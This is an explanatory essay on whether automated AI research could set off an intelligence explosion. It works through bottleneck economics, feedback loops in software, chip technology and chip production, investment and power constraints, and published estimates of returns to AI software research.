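Charles Jones, the economist behind the Jones equation, calls the slow steps weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI helps research in any field: the share of tasks that AI performs (*a* in the formula), its productivity at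 those tasks (*s*), and the strength of the bottlenecks.

That strength varies because research steps don't always come in fixed proportions. A laboratory that is short of good ideas can partly make up for it by trying more mediocre ones. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is zero when the proportions are fixed. If σ is below one, output stays finite even with an infinite supply of some inputs.

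Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a σ of 0.3 in a model of the whole United States economy. They calculate that if cognitive work made up a third of the economy and machines did all of it with infinite productivity, total output would rise by only about 18 percent.

This low figure assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work don't move to other tasks. If they did, and were equally good at those tasks, the same model would give a gain of nearly 80 percent. The assumption matters even more in research. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and σ is 0.3. Research becomes about 2.7 times as fast if people stay where they were, and about 27 times as fast if they all move to the remaining 10 percent. The tenfold limit in the table assumes that people move but that tasks must be done in fixed proportions. A little flexibility in those proportions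 raises the limit considerably, but it remains finite.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as automation spreads and speeds up the search for new ideas. If automation continues as it has across American business, economic growth in their simulation rises from about 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer sector has, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If machines can never do the last few percent of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year.

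In the business-as-usual simulations, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not some tasks always need humans, so economists could not tell the two paths apart from growth alone. The simulations also rest on shaky data, since Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking a ChatGPT research tool which tasks machines had taken over. They call this measurement "heroic" and their results preliminary.

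### How long do the last steps resist?

Proponents of a software intelligence explosion can reply that fully automated AI research has no human steps. Many of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building, are not part of writing and testing software, so proponents can accept the arithmetic of weak links and still expect the last human steps in AI research to disappear soon.

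How those steps are automated matters as much as when. Suppose people now do half of the research work, and AI does its share instantly. If AI takes over another ten percentage points each year, the maximum speed-up rises from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 over four years, and in the fifth year there is no limit. If the human share halves each year instead, the maximum speed-up doubles each year and reaches 32 after four years, but some human work always remains. In the first case, weak links would therefore keep research looking slow until shortly before full automation, while in the second they would allow a large speed-up early on but always limit it.

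In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger who heard Charles Jones speak calls much of the talk sensible but expects the economy to be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. That is about three times the rate in Jones and Tonetti's computer-sector simulation. The blogger's forecast is higher because the blogger expects automation to arrive earlier than Jones assumes.

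Companies might also redesign research so that it no longer needs the awkward step. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a Substack essay, compares this with the Indian drug industry of the 1990s, which got around the bottlenecks of Western research by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes. Even so, the industry spent years on trial and error and dealing with regulators. The essay also lists taste, creativity and bureaucracy as things that could slow the last 5 percent of the work, and better AI software wouldn't automatically remove bureaucracy.

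### Data and deployment experience

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who helped to test the Jones equation, argue along with Matthew Barnett and others that AI progress depends more on data, deployment experience and scale than on researchers' thinking. If they are right, even a fully automated research staff might lack inputs that more thinking can't supply.

If they are right, the Jones equation attributes to research labour some progress that came from other inputs. Suppose software efficiency has grown twice as fast as the number of researchers, which suggests an r of 2, but user data grew as fast as the number of researchers and contributed just as much to progress. The researchers then account for an r of only 1. After full automation, the AI workforce would grow with software efficiency, but user data might not, in which case progress would no longer accelerate.

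Developers learn from deployment where a model succeeds and fails, and they get data for improving the next one. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that customer revenue eventually has to justify the cost of training. Toby Ord notes that the big recent gains have come mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer and training can repeat attempt and correction many times. Most other skills can't be checked this way. In Ord's example, an AI that learned to run a café by this method would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Some experience also takes calendar time, because even many copies of an AI can't learn from events that haven't happened yet.

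AI research, however, is more like programming than running a café. Many experiments produce a score within hours or days, and a company can collect data from its own AI researchers without selling anything. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Feedback could speed up progress in narrow capabilities with little help from customers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument by Ho and others that most progress in algorithms has let models get more out of the same data, so data need not become a bottleneck.

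This reply is more convincing for a burst of progress in algorithms than for the whole route to superintelligence, which requires both broad and narrow capabilities. A system could also become excellent at optimising whatever has a clear score while the rest of AI research lags behind. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this narrowness could slow the feedback loop.

### Choosing problems and finding new approaches

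AI has taken over programming more visibly than any other part of AI research, and Ord thinks many people mistake programming for the whole job. Researchers also decide which experiments to run, notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new architectures. In July 2026 he said that AI systems had not yet demonstrated these strategic abilities. If programming is half the work and research always needs the same proportion of programming to other tasks, making programming instant would at most double the speed of research.

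Ord thinks much depends on how far progress consists of hill-climbing, which means improving an existing design through many small steps. AI may already be able to do that, but he is less sure about rare creative ideas such as connectionism, the approach of building intelligence from networks of simple connected units. In mathematics, Ord was impressed when AI disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, because the disproof connected two areas that nobody had known to be related. But mathematicians also have to choose interesting questions from an infinite supply, and occasionally someone creates a new field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory.

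Human judgement is hard to scale up. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a company keeps adding computing power for AI agents but still depends on people for research taste, each addition helps less than the last. Ord points out that researchers who hand a four-hour task to AI miss the understanding they would have gained by doing it. Heavy use of AI could therefore weaken the human judgement that the company is already short of.

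Eth and Davidson can answer that their argument doesn't require a new paradigm like connectionism, so AI that is good at improving existing approaches might be enough for a while. But each approach can only be improved so far, and returns would probably fall sooner if nobody found a new one. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes exploiting an existing paradigm from creating one, and allows that AI might help create new paradigms in the coming decade, at first in partnership with human researchers.

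AI might also learn judgement the way it has learned other skills, as the AI Futures Project's model assumes. Ord accepts that machines may eventually automate these abilities too, but adds that AI has repeatedly reached what looked like the final step, only for people to discover another one beyond it. That is a good reason to distrust early dates for full automation, but it doesn't show that there will always be another step.

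### Large speed-ups without a runaway

These sceptics do not rule out very fast progress. Thorstad objects to growth through many orders of magnitude, but says that diminishing research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. In both of Jones and Tonetti's main simulations, economic growth accelerates for decades. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts faster model development and perhaps very high economic growth, but doubts that the wider economy will start growing faster than exponentially this decade.

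Work that AI hasn't automated limits how much it can speed up research. If AI did 90 percent of research instantly and people did the rest, research could become ten times as fast without any self-sustaining acceleration. That is more than the median speed-up at full automation in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which is a factor of 8.

The effect of a one-off jump like this on the growth rate would fade as the easy ideas ran out, but it could still be large. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months, research suddenly becomes ten times as fast, and research effort then stops growing. With β = 1, software becomes ten times as efficient in about eight months, compared with twenty months at the old pace. By then the percentage growth rate is back to its level before the jump.

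Some philosophers defend this middle position. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is better supported but nearly as worrying for AI safety. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but takes seriously the possibility that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

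Ord thinks a self-sustaining explosion is credible but probably won't happen. Even a temporary acceleration worries him. When progress is steady, a laboratory that starts one year behind the leader stays about one year behind. If progress suddenly speeds up for the leader, the same laboratory could fall behind by many years' worth of progress, which would increase the pressure to race. And if five years of progress happened in one, people might never see the smaller failures that would otherwise lead them to regulate AI or make it safer.

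## The case that acceleration depends on chips and money as well

Eth and Davidson hold the stock of chips fixed to test whether better software alone could sustain acceleration. But the world's stock of AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI could speed up this growth by designing better chips, building more of them or earning the money to buy them. AI progress as a whole could then accelerate even if the returns to software research are below one.

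### Three loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, which Eth and Davidson study, AI does the research at companies such as OpenAI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research at hardware companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes machines for chip factories). The same number of factories can then produce faster chips, which train and run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to running the factories, so the number of chips grows too.

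The loops differ in how long each cycle takes. A leading model takes about three months to train, although fine-tuning an existing one is much quicker. Manufacturers need many months to fit a new chip technology into their factories and then produce enough chips to make a difference. New chip factories take years to build.

Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the same order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can study their own workflows and generate the training data themselves. Chip research is more varied, and much of the knowledge is held at other companies, where it passes from master to apprentice. Its experiments also need physical equipment, which makes it harder to give an AI automatic feedback. Production comes last because it requires advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

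Earlier loops would keep running when later ones started, so this order leads to three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop, an "AI-technology" explosion needs the software and chip research loops, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three. The table gives Forethought's very rough estimates for each loop by itself.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute |
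|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (months) | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips (many months) | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

The chance of acceleration rises to about 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and to about 90 percent for all three loops. These estimates are judgements based on patchy data and leave out regulation and war.

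The evidence for chip technology is fairly good. Each doubling of hardware research has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, which is close to the figure implied by Thorstad's semiconductor example. But research effort in this industry includes expensive equipment as well as thinking, and automated researchers would at first add only thinking, so the relevant return is lower. Room for improvement is also limited, and Forethought expects only about another hundredfold gain from the current type of chip. The millionfold figure depends on engineers approaching Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy for ordinary computation.

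Chip production has the best odds of accelerating because it can grow without new ideas. If robots can build everything that goes into robots and chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Output would then grow exponentially, and any improvement in the robots would make that growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could slow the process, though innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past. Trammell and Korinek similarly find in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic literature, that machines able to make more machines would raise economic growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

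### Sectors that speed each other up

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones expressed Good's argument as a simple equation, which has the same form as the Jones equation with automated labour. Only one thing improves in such an equation, so it can't describe software and chips that improve each other.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

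The exact condition uses a grid of elasticities called the feedback matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which one sector's pace of progress rises when the level of the same or another sector rises by one percent. Pace is the absolute improvement per year, so a sector's percentage growth rate rises only if its pace rises by a larger percentage than its level.

Suppose there are only two sectors, software and chips, with these effects:

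| | Software improves by 1% | Chips improve by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the pace of software progress | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| Effect on the pace of chip progress | +0.5% | +0.6% |

If software improves by one percent while chips stay the same, software's pace rises by 0.6 percent, so its percentage growth slows. (In the Jones equation with automated labour, this figure is 1+λ−β. It equals 0.6 if, for example, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.8, which makes r 0.5.) The growth of chips would slow in the same way if only chips improved. But if both improve by one percent, the pace of each rises by 1.1 percent, with 0.6 from its own improvement and 0.5 from the other's, so the percentage growth of both speeds up.

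The figure of 1.1 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. In this example the two sectors improve by equal percentages, but in general some sectors may improve faster than others. Any such network has a mix of improvements that raises each sector's pace by the same multiple of its own improvement. That multiple is the dominant eigenvalue, and growth is explosive if it exceeds one.

Each sector has to help the other. In the example, each sector falls 0.4 short of the threshold by itself, and the pair accelerates only if the product of the two cross-effects exceeds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Cross-effects of 0.5 and 0.5 are enough because their product is 0.25, but with 0.9 and 0.1, which have the same sum, the product is only 0.09 and the pair slows down. Faster chips could therefore greatly help software research without causing an explosion, if better software did little for chip research.

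An eigenvalue of 1.1 also gives a fairly slow explosion. Each doubling of both sectors takes 93 percent as long as the one before. The infinite series of doublings takes about 15 years if the first takes one year, and about 60 if the first takes four.

### How much automation would be enough?

The four economists report more results in a later column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In their model, whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of the economy, how quickly returns diminish in each research sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. If AI performed the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 percent would be enough for explosive growth, and 8 percent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has several times the effect of automating one in final goods production, because research returns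 have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

A threshold of 13 percent is surprisingly low, and it depends on an assumption about bottlenecks. The model combines tasks with a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, so a shortage of human work never caps output. As a simplified example, if labour were the only input and AI took over 13 percent of the work, supplying a thousand times as much labour for those tasks as people did, output would become about 2.5 times as large under Cobb-Douglas, and more AI labour would raise it further. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, even infinite AI labour would raise output by only about 6 percent, unless the people who used to do the work moved to other tasks.

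Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but they show that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to offset them. Fast automation can also produce explosive growth in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, so the two groups agree on much of the mechanism. They disagree mainly about how soon AI will automate the remaining tasks, which neither model can predict.

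The paper by Davidson and colleagues includes a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. The economy reaches a singularity, at which output becomes infinite, within six years. The simulation leaves out the bottlenecks. It also assumes full automation of software research, so the six years begin only once AI can do the parts of the job that sceptics expect to be automated last. The column calls the calculation illustrative and back-of-the-envelope, and warns that an economy close to the threshold might take many decades to reach the same point. The simulation is good evidence that a little automation elsewhere can add a lot to automated software research, but poor evidence for when a singularity would happen.

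### Paying for the chips

Revenue from AI can create a feedback loop even if AI contributes nothing to chip research. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how. With twice as much computing power, a company can run twice as many AI workers, which could earn it almost twice as much revenue. It can also train better models, which should raise the value of each worker. The company then spends the additional revenue on more chips. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than that for the software loop.

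More computing power reliably produces better AI, but the revenue is less certain. A company will give its first million AI workers the most valuable jobs it can find, so the next million will bring in less. If every AI company expands at once, they may also bid up the price of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues include this kind of investment in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Three contributions have to add up to more than one: the software loop, the additional training compute and data that higher income pays for, and the additional computing power for experiments and AI researchers. If the software loop contributes 0.6, investment has to contribute more than 0.4. Both investment terms depend on how much income rises when AI improves, and they are zero if it doesn't rise.

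"Income" can mean one company's revenue or a whole economy's output, and the evidence for the two differs greatly. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop already operates inside these companies. But in a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten reported that AI had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. AI companies get most of their money from investors rather than customers, so the loop currently depends on what investors expect AI to earn.

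Eventually the wider economy has to produce enough to pay for this investment. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend about twice that in 2026, or roughly 2.5 percent of the country's gross domestic product (GDP). If this spending kept doubling every year while GDP stayed the same, it would reach 20 percent of GDP in 2029, about as much as the United States now invests in everything, and would exceed GDP by 2032.

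Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the network model, develops this objection in a forthcoming essay, *Running out of GDP*. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research. This argument is consistent with the network model. If AI raises output enough, the economy grows along with AI spending, which is the economic feedback loop. If it doesn't, AI spending can't outgrow the economy for long, and after that computing power can grow faster than GDP only to the extent that chips get cheaper.

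Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to output. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to increase American GDP by less than 2 percent over ten years, with forecasters who think world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year. If Acemoglu is right, the five technology firms already invest more each year than AI will be adding to annual output a decade from now. Potlogea and Ho helped build GATE, an economic model in which AI causes surges of growth more easily than they had expected and justifies much larger investments than companies make today. The investments pay off in GATE because AI later automates a large part of the economy, so investors who doubt that this will happen can't take reassurance from the result.

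*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on an online forum, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Scaling that took about six years around the release of ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. The post was written when GPT-4.5 was one of the leading models, and AI companies' revenue and spending have grown a great deal since. That growth could delay the slowdown, but spending can't outgrow GDP indefinitely, so the slowdown is hard to avoid altogether unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

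### Building the chips and powering them

Even with unlimited money, large projects take time. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between starting a project and using it. Investors are also unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once when the returns are uncertain. They prefer to invest some and see what the resulting products earn before deciding whether to invest more, and this cycle gets longer as the projects get bigger.

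At the time of Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of computing power, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.9 years. If OpenAI kept starting projects on the same schedule but each tenfold increase took a year longer to complete (3.9 years), growth would slow to 1.8-fold a year but not stop.

The construction of chip factories seems to be limited by time rather than money. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the physical demands of AI, Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could have paid for all of TSMC's investment over the previous three years. TSMC had invested about $150 billion over five years, much less than the technology firms now spend in one. The AI industry could afford many more factories, but manufacturers have to decide to build them years before they know whether the demand will last. AI chips also need large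 amounts of fast memory, so the three companies that make nearly all of it (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) have to expand as well.

Electricity is another constraint. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he wants a factory able to produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. A year's output would use 52 gigawatts, about a tenth of average electricity consumption in the United States. Power stations and transmission lines would have to grow at the same pace.

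Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The cancelled projects were worth $85 billion over three years. That is less than a quarter of what the five largest technology firms invested in 2025 alone, and developers can build some of the capacity elsewhere, so the effect on total computing power has probably been small. The effect could grow if the opposition turns into national policy.

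### Slower, and easier to see

Better software can run on chips a company already owns, but a better chip is of little use until a factory has produced it in large numbers, and a company has to receive revenue before it can spend it. These delays are the main reason to expect an explosion to be slower if it needs chips and money than if it needs only software.

The slower route would also be easier for outsiders to observe. A software explosion could happen inside one company's existing data centres, with little visible until the company released a product. Doubling the world's chip factories would be impossible to hide, and the spending would appear in company accounts and eventually in national economic statistics.

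More people would also have influence over an acceleration that depended on more than software. Forethought expects a software explosion to happen most likely in the United States, where most of the chips are, and thinks it could concentrate power in a single company. An AI-technology explosion would also depend on the countries that supply the chip industry, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and construction on a huge scale, which may favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

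Progress that starts slowly can still become fast. In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, software and chip research are too weak to sustain acceleration, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024. Effective compute eventually doubles every few months or faster because the physical limits are so distant. In the "bumpy" scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after about a thousandfold improvement, and the chip loops take over some time later.

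The "rapid" scenario would remove most of the warning time. In it, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds much faster ways to build factories and print chips. The chip loops then start at high speed before the software gains have noticeably slowed.

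## How quickly AI research gets harder

In Forethought's "rapid" scenario, software progress keeps accelerating for months on existing chips. In the basic model, this requires returns to research, r, to be above one. AI research is not yet fully automated anywhere, so every estimate of r comes from comparing how much effort human researchers put in with how much the software improved. Applying such an estimate to an automated workforce assumes that AI researchers will get the same returns as people did.

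### Reading r from two growth rates

The Jones equation gives r as λ/β, but measuring the two exponents separately takes detailed records that hardly any field has kept. Cunningham and colleagues use a shortcut that needs only two growth rates. Write g_A for the growth rate of software efficiency and g_R for the growth rate of research effort. The Jones equation then implies:

growth rate of g_A = λ · g_R − β · g_A

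Growing effort pushes the pace of progress up, and the depletion of easy ideas pulls it down. At a steady pace the left side is zero, so g_A ÷ g_R equals λ/β, or r, as before. (These are continuous growth rates. With yearly multiples, one divides the logarithms, so tenfold progress from a threefold rise in effort gives log 10 ÷ log 3, or 2.1.)

The ratio underestimates r while progress is speeding up and overestimates it while progress is slowing down. If a laboratory freezes its research budget, its effort stops growing but its software keeps improving for a while, so the ratio is infinite whatever the true r. If r is 1 and effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year, a sudden jump to tenfold yearly growth in effort lowers the ratio to 0.48, because efficiency at first still only triples. These errors fade slowly. With λ = 0.5 and effort tripling yearly, a small gap between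 the actual pace and the steady one takes about 15 months to halve.

A similar jump may be happening now. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this surge out of their calculation, partly because the rate of software progress they use is from 2024. They leave measurement away from the steady path to future work. Until that work is done, new data could give a worse estimate of r than old data.

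### From farms to chip factories

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, brought this question to wide attention. The paper compared research effort with the resulting progress, both in the whole American economy and in separate industries. Keeping progress steady took more and more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

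Their figures imply an r of about 0.32 for the whole economy, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises work by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. At that value, doubling productivity takes just over three doublings of research effort, or nearly nine times as much. Erdil and his co-authors repeated the calculation and got 0.25, which raises the requirement to sixteen times as much.

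Computer hardware is at the other extreme. Davidson estimates that its historical r is about 7, and that r for graphics chips was about 5 between 2006 and 2022, though he and Eth think both figures may be somewhat too high.

r varies more than twentyfold across these cases, so they don't show whether it is above or below one for AI software. The figure for the whole economy is also a poor guide to a single field, because measured productivity depends on much besides research.

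### Chess engines and other software

Erdil and his co-authors looked for software with better records and found the best in Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how much each change they adopt improves its play. Stockfish also plays better with more computing time, so the researchers could convert each gain in strength into an equivalent amount of computing time. They measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. This gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of one is only slightly more than one standard error away.

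For four other kinds of software, they had just one number for progress, the average growth of efficiency over several years. They counted the authors of relevant papers as effort, started with a deliberately vague guess about r and updated it on that one number. Forethought's Eth and Davidson list the central results:

| Kind of software | Progress measured in | Effort measured in | Central estimate of r |
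|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | Playing strength, converted to computing time | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (finding the best option under linear constraints) | Solver efficiency | Authors of papers | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Training compute | Authors of papers | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Amount of training experience | Authors of papers | 1.6 |
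| SAT solvers (checking whether a logical formula can be true) | Solver efficiency | Authors of papers | 3.5 |

None of the four higher estimates is significantly above one. For image recognition, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.8 to 2.4. Each field has only one data point, so nobody can check whether the Jones equation fits. Epoch AI therefore gives the most weight to chess, the only estimate below one, but still finds it very plausible that software returns exceed one.

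The chess estimate is an imperfect guide because its input is a count of tests. It measures what Stockfish gains from more testing, which takes computing power as well as ideas. The other estimates have a problem with their outputs. The basic feedback loop depends on how much compute it takes to *run* an AI researcher, but the image-recognition estimate measures the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning estimate measures how much experience a system needs.

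### How Eth and Davidson get from 1.4 to a range

Eth and Davidson begin with image recognition because it is the closest of the five to today's leading AI systems. As a rough check, they also look at algorithms in general, using a survey in which the median algorithm family became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems. Meanwhile, American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year, which suggests an r of about 4. They rightly advise particular caution about this estimate, because few programmers invent algorithms. Progress also varied enormously between families, and nearly half hardly improved at all.

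They then make three adjustments:

- Better training methods multiply with other gains, such as fine-tuning and techniques that let a model produce text faster. Counting these could raise r by up to a factor of 2.
- Efficiency figures miss most new capabilities. Counting them could plausibly double r again.
- Past researchers had more computing power every year, and an automated workforce on a fixed stock of chips would not. This roughly halves the estimate.

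The two upward adjustments bring their range to about 1 to 4, and the downward one then brings it to about 0.5 to 2. All three adjustments are judgements, and each changes r by about as much as the gap between 0.8 and 1.6, so they matter at least as much as the data. The upward adjustments may also be too large. If research on fine-tuning has grown faster than the rest of the field, which seems likely, counting its gains also means counting its faster-growing workforce, and r rises by less than a factor of 2.

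The median r of 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's simulation and much of their 60 percent chance that software progress accelerates come from the same image-recognition estimate. That estimate depends on which measurement of progress is used. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022, whereas OpenAI had earlier found a doubling time of 16 months for 2012 to 2019. If effort grew equally fast in both periods, the slower rate would lower r from 1.4 to about 0.8.

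### How fast is AI software improving?

For language models, the usual starting point is a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and co-authors, mostly at Epoch AI. They estimated that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given level of performance fell by about two-thirds each year between 2012 and 2023. Their 95 percent confidence interval had efficiency doubling every 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to growing 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. If research effort triples every year, that interval alone allows an r from 0.5 to 1.5.

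Later estimates widen the range. A list compiled by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026 includes 3.5-fold progress a year from Whitfill and co-authors (2025) and tenfold from Anson Ho (February 2026), the newest estimate listed. Both cover the whole process of building a model. Gundlach and co-authors (2025) argue that pretraining methods have improved only 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into most models since 2024, and an efficiency estimate can't be much more accurate than the compute estimate behind it.

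Research effort is no easier to measure. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total effort triples each year. The table shows the value of r that each rate of progress would imply under that assumption, and how r changes if effort grows a little more slowly or quickly.

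| Estimate of yearly software progress | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly | r if effort quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and co-authors, 2025, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and co-authors, 2025, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold (Ho and co-authors, 2024) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3.5-fold (Whitfill and co-authors, 2025) | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
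| 10-fold (Anson Ho, 2026) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Progress accelerates much faster with an r of 2.1 than with an r of 1.1. If λ = 0.5 and r stays constant, an r of 1.1 halves the time per doubling after about 22 doublings, when software is about four million times as efficient. An r of 2.1 halves it after about four doublings, while with an r of exactly 1.0 it never falls.

Averaging the rows would be a mistake because the slower rates cover only pretraining, while the faster ones also include fine-tuning and everything else that happens afterwards. The faster rates are closer to what matters for the feedback loop, which is a good reason to lean towards them. But pretraining gains are easier to measure, because researchers can train old and new designs and compare them, whereas the value of later training depends on which abilities one tests.

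### What history can't separate

Companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so even exact growth rates wouldn't be enough to tell which of the two produced the progress.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have examined the weaknesses of these estimates, using figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and compute about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency tripled. These figures are consistent with either staff or compute producing the entire efficiency gain. If it all came from staff, r for researchers is 1.3, and a growing automated workforce could sustain an acceleration. If it all came from compute, additional researchers achieve nothing.

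Ho and Whitfill use spending to divide the credit for progress between staff and compute, because a sensible company will spend more on the input that helps more. They guess that compute takes about two thirds of research budgets. With these weights, effort grew 3.2-fold a year, which gives an r of about 0.96. This return assumes that staff and compute grow together. If only the workforce grows, and each input keeps its share of the credit, the return is a third of that, or about 0.3. The same correction puts all their other estimates below one. It reduces the return more than Eth and Davidson's halving does, and it depends on how well additional thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

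Data causes a similar confusion. Researchers usually calculate software progress by taking the improvement in AI capability, subtracting what the additional training compute explains, and attributing the rest to software. Better data therefore counts as better software. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of that is research, such as finding a better way to filter web pages, and an automated workforce could do it. But companies also pay specialists to write training examples, and the resulting gains come from higher spending rather than better algorithms. There are hardly any public estimates of what companies spend on data, so nobody can properly correct r for it.

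Past effort is also badly recorded. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate of r for language models by counting papers on language processing instead of OpenAI's staff and chips. The central estimate was higher than those for image recognition and reinforcement learning, and its 90 percent range lay above one. The estimate of r for language models is therefore either well above one or slightly below it, depending on what counts as effort.

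Neither count measures research effort accurately. A count of language papers leaves out work in other fields that language models depend on, such as residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and came from research on images. A count of one company's staff leaves out all of academia and also includes people who do no research. Ho and Whitfill think that academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of companies. Including them would therefore lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

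### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical analysis of this kind of historical data won't settle much, and that researchers should run experiments instead. A company could randomly give some teams more computing power than others and compare what they discover. Because chance would decide who got the compute, it would no longer rise in step with talent and staff, so its effect could be separated from theirs. Other experiments could retrain models with old algorithms on new data, and new algorithms on old data, to see whether the algorithms or the data made the difference, or check whether methods developed on small models also work on large ones.

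They also doubt that the Jones equation can support the conclusions drawn from it. Economists designed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, but here it has to describe effort growing by orders of magnitude. It puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Like Ord, they object that most versions only add copies of AI researchers, and even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would be of little use.

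Ho and Whitfill admit that experiments have limits too. Testing whether an idea works in the largest models requires training one, which only a few companies can afford. As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

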